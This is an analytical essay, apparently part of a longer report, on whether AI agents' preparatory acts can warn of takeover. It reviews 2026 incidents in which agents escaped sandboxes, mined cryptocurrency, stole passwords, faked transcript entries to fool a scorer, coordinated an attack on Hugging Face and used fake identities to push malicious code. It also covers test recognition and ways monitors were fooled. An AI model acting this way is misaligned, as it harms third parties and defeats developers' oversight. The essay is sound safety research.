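The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so it is imprecise. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation r from n points is to convert it to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.22 with a 95% margin of error of 0.62, which converts back to an interval of about 0.54 to 0.95 for r. The relationship is probably real but could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect. The chart of the scores also includes versions of three Qwen models with their reasoning switched off. If the correlation included them, n would be 16 and the interval would be 0.59 to 0.94.

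Both intervals assume that the models are independent, but five of the 13 belong to the Qwen family and probably behave similarly. The correlation of 0.57 comes from 260 pairs, but these cover the same 13 models in the same 20 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 260 independent pairs would. A correlation of that size accounts for only about a third of the variation in failure rates.

A more serious problem is that a model's ability to evade the monitor raises its score, and evading the monitor is also half the definition of failure. The correlation is therefore partly between two measures of the same ability. Evasion also varied more between models than motive or capability did, so it may account for much of the correlation. Huang and colleagues could check this by counting every harmful act, whether or not the monitor caught it, and by comparing the full score with each factor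 alone. They report neither analysis, so we cannot tell whether motive and capability add anything to a simple test of evasion.

The simulated cases also share the weakness of Apollo's tests. In the malware scenario, the agent had instructions to keep a hidden copy of the sample, although the user had asked it to delete the sample. In the contest for memory, the instructions described shutting down rivals as a normal way to compete. A model that follows any instruction would fail many of these cases without having any aim of its own. It might well get a high motive score too, since sycophancy is one of the five motives. Lax safety training could therefore raise both a model's motive score and its failure rate.

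The comparison within individual models partly addresses this, because a generally lax model should be lax in every scenario. For Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, which are two of the stronger cases, the score also distinguished scenarios where the model often failed from those where it seldom did, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82.

None of the 400 cases is a takeover attempt, and the study does not follow any agent from a small act to a larger one. It shows that models which do badly on one set of tests tend to do badly on another. A warning sign, however, has to appear in an agent's record before that same agent does something worse. An experiment could test this by giving agents weeks of work, with chances to gather resources early on and a tempting opportunity to seize control later, and then checking whether the agents that gathered resources were the ones that seized control. Ruan and colleagues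 propose future research on a similar setup, in which agents could accumulate resources or build trust.

### Models that recognise a test

These experiments are least likely to expose the agent most likely to take over without warning. The agent described earlier would take a password only if the risk of detection were below about 14%. In a laboratory, the password opens nothing and researchers read every command, so taking it would expose the agent for no gain. Being in a test is therefore as bad for the agent as being detected, so even if nobody would catch it in real use, it should leave the password alone whenever it sees more than about a 14% chance that it is in a test.

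Such an agent would look very safe on Huang and colleagues' score. Suppose its true values are 0.5 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for evasion, for a score of 0.175, slightly above the riskiest of the 13 models. In the tests, it shows almost no bad motives, so its motive score is 0.1. It scores 0.9 on situational awareness but refrains from the other four kinds of evasion, so its evasion score is 0.18. Its measured overall score is then about 0.01, far below the safest model in the study. It would behave just as well in the 400 simulated cases, and its low score and low failure rate would make the correlation between the two look stronger.

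Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI activity came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Bengio and colleagues cite this ability as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder.

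A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one. Searching a model's written reasoning for suspicion will therefore miss many cases. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of deliberate underperformance and found no model reasoning about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

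It is less clear how often this recognition changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it did not. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most blatant dangers may have both looked like tests and made the right answer obvious. Overall, the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the correct answer might be to refuse, but then guessed that the expected response was to pour the liquid, and poured it.

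Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model plays along with a story or sees that its actions have no consequences. This may partly explain the high rates in scenarios with dramatic memos and threats. More realistic tests would reduce both errors. They would also make an agent more likely to mistake real work for a test, so an agent that behaves well only to pass tests would have to leave real passwords alone too.

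Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

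## Preparatory-looking acts in the AI incidents of 2026

Reports in 2026 described several exercises for AI agents that had spilled over into real computer systems. Agents collected passwords, reached the internet from restricted environments and, in one exercise, invented human identities. The four incidents below all began in training or testing, so some of the models may have thought that nothing real was at stake. But experimenters had not planted most of these opportunities.

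| Incident | What the agents had to do | Closest class of preparatory step | Likeliest aim | Who noticed first | Delay before the operator knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, an Alibaba-linked model (reported March) | Practise software tasks | Acquiring resources, gaining access | Unclear | A cloud firewall | Not stated, but alarms recurred over several runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Escape a sandbox and message a researcher | Gaining access | Showing that it had succeeded | The researcher, from the model's own email | Not stated for the part nobody requested |
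| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face (July) | Exploit flaws in test software | Gaining access, learning how a monitor responds | Passing the test | Hugging Face | 9 days from the break-in, 73 from the first known attempt to get online |
| UK AI Security Institute tests (August) | Retrieve data from a simulated network | Gaining access | Solving the challenge | Apparently a GitHub user | Up to 3 days |

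### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a model for carrying out long software tasks. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised in sandboxes where it could run code and use software tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised an alarm about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing power into money.

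The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alarms kept returning at irregular intervals, and when the developers compared the times with their training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running code. The agent had diverted chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. In one case, it had also opened a type of connection to an outside machine that can let someone get in past a firewall.

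An agent planning to operate outside its developer's control would need money and a way out, so these acts look a lot like preparation. They are also hard to explain as attempts to finish a task, because the prompts did not ask for mining or an outside connection and the tasks did not require either. *Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which gives a cause but does not say what the agent was trying to achieve. Its account of the incident includes none of the agent's reasoning and does not identify the outside machine or the recipient of any money.

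The explanation may be more mundane. Mining scripts are common online, and an agent trying out vast numbers of commands might reproduce one it had seen. A malicious file in one of the practice projects might also have prompted the agent's behavior. Of the four cases, this one looks most like preparation for something beyond the task, but it also has the least public information available.

### An escape that somebody had ordered

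Anthropic described the second incident in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few services, but the model gained access to the wider internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email.

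The model had been told to do both of these things, so they show its capability rather than its propensity. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic interprets this as the model trying to demonstrate its success. A plotting agent might publish an escape route for other copies to use, but this would be a poor plan because Anthropic could read the same pages and close the route. The model never showed that it could reach its own weights, which were on a separate system.

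The same document describes less famous but more informative episodes. While working for Anthropic's staff, earlier versions of the model searched the memory of running programs for passwords, and sometimes obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during such episodes, found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, and concluded that these versions were aware they were being deceptive.

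Anthropic is nevertheless fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and was trying to complete its assigned tasks, though by means users would not have wanted. It acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

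In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox without direct internet access to contain them. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

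Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

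Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They hoped to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the agents could have simply handed in their flags.

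OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as a search for the solutions themselves. Wijk and colleagues think understanding the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which is unusually good evidence, but they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, and they could not question the main model involved.

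Breaking into Hugging Face was clearly a way of gaining access. The agents also studied the scorer systematically, which resembles learning how monitors respond. Some arranged to pass information about the scoring process to the others after submitting their own answers. Others learned to make the record show one command while they ran a different one. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, all of them small trials. Whenever agents explained this tampering in their reasoning, they were targeting the automated scorer rather than a human reader, but the same trick could help an agent hide from people.

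The sources disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI was referring to different logs, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

### Ten weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI's later technical report traces the agents' behaviour back to May. On 8 May, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without the internet, and it tried and failed to get online through the software service. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using both the message board and forbidden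 internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. When testing resumed on 7 July, the people in charge of incident response had still not grasped the significance of the messages between agents, according to OpenAI, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

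Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unrelated activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found that they held passwords stolen from Hugging Face.

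Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the affair in its title, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders of 27 June had good evidence two weeks before the break-in, but judged that it did not justify interrupting the work. Grabo and Betts described this kind of failure in human intelligence services.

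### Fake identities on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the fourth incident in its own testing. Its agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents misused access they already had, so AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that none of them escaped from a sandbox.

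AISI ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models and two versions of the simulated network. In 10 of those runs, a figure press reports often repeated, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which must therefore account for the other nine runs, about a fifth of its 43. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

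In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. A GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious. The agent then rewrote its history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the code by accident. The Record adds that the agent timed further fake endorsements to look independent. A human maintainer refused the code.

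The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but it behaved the same way in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that the developers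 were real often did not stop it.

### Finishing the task as a rival explanation

In every case except ROME's, the organisation running the agents concluded that they were trying to complete or pass the exercise. This explanation covers some acts that would look sinister on their own. Anthropic (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise on a network that should not have been connected to the internet but was. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials so that it could buy a phone number. It needed the number to register an email address, and it needed the address to publish a malicious software package meant to get it closer to the flag.

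OpenAI's review of its training suggests how such habits develop. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. The agent explored the computer, gave itself full control and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. An agent can learn that extra access is useful from a series of tasks in which such access helped it succeed, even if it has no plan for the future.

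The evidence about the models' aims comes largely from what they wrote while working, which can mislead. In July, Anthropic explained three of its incidents, including the search for cryptocurrency, by saying that its models had thought they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and regrets relying on the model's own account of its beliefs.

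A model's account of its aims deserves the same caution, but here the model's conduct gives that account some independent support. An agent with an all-or-nothing payoff has no use for a good test score, unless it expects the score to get it wider access. It would be foolish to use up an unknown software flaw and a set of stolen passwords for a good score. The agents at OpenAI also wrote openly about cheating and deception in reasoning that their developer could read, which a careful plotter would avoid.

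Some agents, however, knowingly ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others, so "finishing the task" is not quite accurate for all of them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack and stayed active during it, more than 90% took part.

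Hubinger and Shah disagree over whether similar AIs would cooperate. These agents had separate tasks and nobody had told them to work together, yet they divided up the labour and followed coordinators. They also sometimes got in each other's way, and some of their efforts broke down in conflict. On the whole, the episode supports Hubinger's expectation that near-identical agents will find cooperation easy. But the agents shared an interest in beating one scorer, which is very different from a shared interest in taking over.

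### The argument over the word "rogue"

Many headlines reported that AI had gone rogue, which most people probably understand to mean that a machine has turned against its makers. An expert quoted in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* uses the phrase more broadly, for agents that take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. All four incidents meet that definition, but so would harmless acts such as booking a better restaurant than the one the user named.

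Critics of the word point out that people had removed the obstacles. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In Khlaaf's view, talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors tend to take stories about danger as signs of power, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks that treating the agents like people protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

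OpenAI's own figures support part of this criticism. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by more than 99%. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a drop that large suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* reports that Anthropic made a similar point about the British tests, saying they took place under "deliberately permissive conditions".

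Newport goes further in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, arguing that getting around internet restrictions and hacking servers is exactly what systems built for ExploitGym are designed to do. This is true of the skills involved but less convincing about the target, because the agents' task was to exploit the software they had received, not to attack another company, and many of them recognised the difference. The argument also doesn't explain why Mythos Preview hunted for passwords during ordinary work.

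Other commentators saw an early form of long-feared behaviour. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told ABC News that the Hugging Face attack was a warning shot and a reason not to make AIs smarter. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, took a middle position in *Scientific American*. Saxe considered the testing perfectly normal and thought the models had simply become capable enough for a failed test to do damage outside the test.

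On this second reading, the agents' lack of grand ambitions matters little. Omohundro's chess robot had none either, and these agents broke into other machines only because doing so might help them pass a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore urges policymakers to ask what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints.

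It is unclear whether the behaviour is getting worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The two readings are compatible, since people were careless and the agents exploited that carelessness in ways nobody had asked for. "Rogue" is a poor word for this if it implies that the agents had adopted goals of their own. The OpenAI agents were arguably not even a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started every one of them. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher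 never intended. That term fits the evidence better.

### Why an ordinary aim weakens the sign

A stolen password is evidence of a takeover plan only to the extent that agents planning a takeover steal passwords more often than other agents do. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is secretly planning a takeover, and that such an agent steals a password half the time. If only one in 1,000 of the other agents steals one, an agent that steals a password has about a one-in-three chance of planning a takeover. If one in 20 of them does, because its task is hard and the password would help, the chance falls to about 1%. The sign has become weaker because agents with no takeover plan now steal passwords too.

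These incidents make the second situation look more realistic, at least for agents with very hard tasks and few restrictions. They also show that concealment and coordination between agents are less reliable signs than they might have seemed. The agent on GitHub, for example, hid evidence from people merely to get its code accepted. The Institute for Security and Technology, which rated the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents Level 2, likewise saw no broader goal behind them.

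Acts that do nothing for the task, or that continue after it has ended, would be stronger warning signs. ROME's mining is the only one of the main incidents that clearly meets the first condition, so it is frustrating that so little is known about its cause. An investigator can apply this test only with a record of what the agent had to do and what it did next. Network traffic alone, which is what Alibaba's firewall monitored, would look the same to a security team whatever the agent's aim.

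Acts with an ordinary aim can still have harmful results. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. The keys served much the same purpose as a hidden account that a misaligned model might leave for its successor, though apparently nobody planned this.

These agents were also easier to catch than a patient one would be, because they crashed a service, sent tens of thousands of messages and argued with strangers in public. An agent that needed one password and had no deadline could have been much quieter. Even so, OpenAI needed more than ten weeks from the first known attempt to get online to understand what was happening. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and found out only while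 collecting transcripts for METR.

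## What systematic monitoring of deployed agents has found

People discovered the incidents of 2026 haphazardly, through a firewall alarm, an email and a stranger on GitHub. The incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it or how many cases went unnoticed. Three groups have tried to find out more systematically. METR examined agents inside AI companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected what users post online. Researchers at the non-profit Arcadia Impact asked what outsiders could observe of an AI that had escaped control.

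### Inside four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies use and monitor AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Huang and colleagues multiply much the same three factors to get a score, whereas METR weighed them by judgement.

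According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives examples of these weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four attempts. METR also drew up 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart.

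As for motive, METR found that agents often cheated on hard tasks. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. On another, it was told to use a particular AI model, but the account for it had no credit left. It noted that the scorer would check only the output, then used a free model it found elsewhere online. An agent that runs out of computing power has an ordinary reason to take more, and 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model might have started a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

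This is very different from wanting to take over. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment started only to finish a difficult task would not be a preparatory step, but it would still leave agents running unmonitored.

METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude, to study what opportunities such an agent would have. He managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. Agents there usually had the same permissions as the employee running them, and some of the computing jobs they could start were not monitored. Stealing model weights would have been harder, since Anthropic and OpenAI both require two people to approve access to them.

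Rein thought that the monitors could easily miss any single bad act. But a rogue model would have to do many things to achieve anything serious, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. METR points out that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. The models of early 2026 could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors that could read this reasoning would have caught them in the same way.

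METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so its conclusion about these limits is now out of date.

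Even in March, the lack of any known rogue deployment was weak evidence about the agents' aims. In the decision model, a patient agent stops preparing when it is too likely to be caught. An agent that shared Rein's estimate would have expected a rogue deployment to be over in weeks, so it would have had little reason to start one, whatever it hoped to do later.

The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also remove details about themselves, and METR disclosed this only where it judged that the removal mattered to its conclusions. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve its working relationships.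 It considered those claims neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the companies have less need of the evaluation than METR has of their cooperation.

### A catalogue of the agents that people caught

For the same project, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. The overreach score measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using computers without permission. The deception score measures what it did to avoid detection. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to stop or discover the act. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation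 or an attempt to shut them down.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it.

None of the 44 incidents in the catalogue involved erased logs, but this does not show that log erasure is rare. An agent that erased its logs successfully would probably go undetected and never appear in the catalogue. The absence would suggest a rate below about 7% only if the catalogue were a random sample of all such incidents, which it is not. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

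The sources of the incidents introduce other biases. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing from more than 100 cases of cheating those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic publishes more detail about its models' misbehavior than other developers do, so these counts don't show whether its models misbehave more. The scores within each tier were also assigned by Claude Opus 4.7, whose own behavior accounts for seven of the incidents.

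The finding about logs may not have stayed true for long, because by July some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had learned, in small trials, to fake commands in their own transcripts.

### What Anthropic's searches missed

Monitoring can also miss an incident that was not concealed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins and announced them in July. But it had overlooked the transcripts of a fourth break-in, carried out by Claude Opus 4.6 in January and discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The second search found the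 same four incidents and no others as severe.

The second search found every case that Anthropic already knew about, which is moderately reassuring. But those cases were easy to find, since they all involved the kind of internet access that the search looked for. It would have missed an agent that quietly did poor safety research, or one that worked out, without going online, how a monitor behaves.

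Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely because the models probably lack strong covert abilities, severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from less severe misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR raised a broader version of this doubt in October.

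In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

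That is worrying for anyone who expects a warning before a takeover attempt. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough, they will become less safe as they improve, and METR doubts that Anthropic would notice. The review is limited because it was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

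### What users post about their agents

People outside the companies also have evidence, because users often post a screenshot when an AI misbehaves. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that named an AI product, used words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

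This produced about 3.39 million posts. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9 according to how strongly it suggested scheming or related behaviour. The researchers told it to assume an ordinary mistake if in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

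Most of these cases are weak. Almost three quarters scored 5, which means misbehaviour seemed more likely than an innocent explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was questionable. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The only case that scored 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

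To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed well with their consensus (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. But 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors, which matter when almost every post is irrelevant. If the model wrongly passed one report in 400, about half of the 895 would be mistakes.

Several of the incidents look like preparatory steps. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord, so it took over another agent's account and kept posting. A Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change code. An agent that was supposed to set up a demonstration account wrote a paid subscription into the company's database. Another, which had too much work, launched a second agent without asking anyone. In each case the agent was apparently just trying to do its job, as in most of the better-known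 incidents of 2026.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming. They also had trouble telling scheming from incompetence, especially in the most damaging cases. For example, one coding agent deleted everything on its user's drive after being told to clear a cache, but it may have misunderstood the instruction.

An incident enters this data only if a user notices it, realises that it matters and is willing to discuss it in public. Many people who use agents at work are not allowed to share what they see. More importantly, when an agent successfully deceives its user, the user has nothing to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and the missing cases probably include the best-hidden ones.

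### How much of the rise could come from more use and more reporting

The most widely quoted result is that incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the first and last 32 days.

| What they counted | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
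| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The increase in incidents is far too large to be chance. People were also posting more about AI misbehaviour in general, and reports rose 1.7-fold. If that were the only change, incidents should also have risen about 1.7-fold, to roughly 110. If Opus 4.6 made scoring errors at a constant rate, those errors would also have grown only as fast as the reports did.

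The rise in reporting volume therefore leaves an increase of about 2.9 times (4.9 divided by 1.7) unexplained. More use of agents could explain all of it. If X users' agents did 2.9 times as much work in February as in October, the number of incidents would rise by that much even if every agent behaved exactly as before. Such an increase in use is quite plausible, because several coding agents and the agent software OpenClaw came out during those months. A shift from chatbots to agents would produce both more incidents and better evidence of them, because an agent can delete a database and leave a log that makes a convincing screenshot, while a chatbot can only say something alarming.

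Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot separate these explanations, because it does not measure how much people used agents. AI companies could help by publishing how many hours their agents worked each month. Researchers could also follow one version of a model over time. Its weights do not change, so a rise in incidents would have to come from how people use it or how often they report incidents.

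Later counts make a steady rise look less likely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs a continuing Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. July may have been a record for a calendar month, but the original study had already found the same rate, about ten incidents a day, in February and March. The rate in June was about five a day. If the observatory's methods stayed the same, incidents fell by half and then recovered while AI models were improving quickly.

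The Hugging Face break-in also became public in July, and the news may have encouraged people to post about their own agents. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers. An event that prompts developers to post more could therefore raise the total substantially.

Counts based on news stories can miss incidents or combine many into one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on the press, contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The OECD's public monitor has a single entry for the whole July total, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so anyone counting its entries would treat more than 300 incidents as one.

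The safest conclusion is that more people encountered agents that overstepped their instructions in early 2026 than in late 2025. This increase matters to anyone who has to deal with the damage, but it does not show that a given agent had become more likely to misbehave on a given task, which is what we would want to know when looking for a change in disposition.

### Signs that an outsider could look for

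In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered how investigators might use open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly available information such as user reports, to find an AI operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists, including people who secure AI systems, investigate human rights abuses and track nuclear proliferation.

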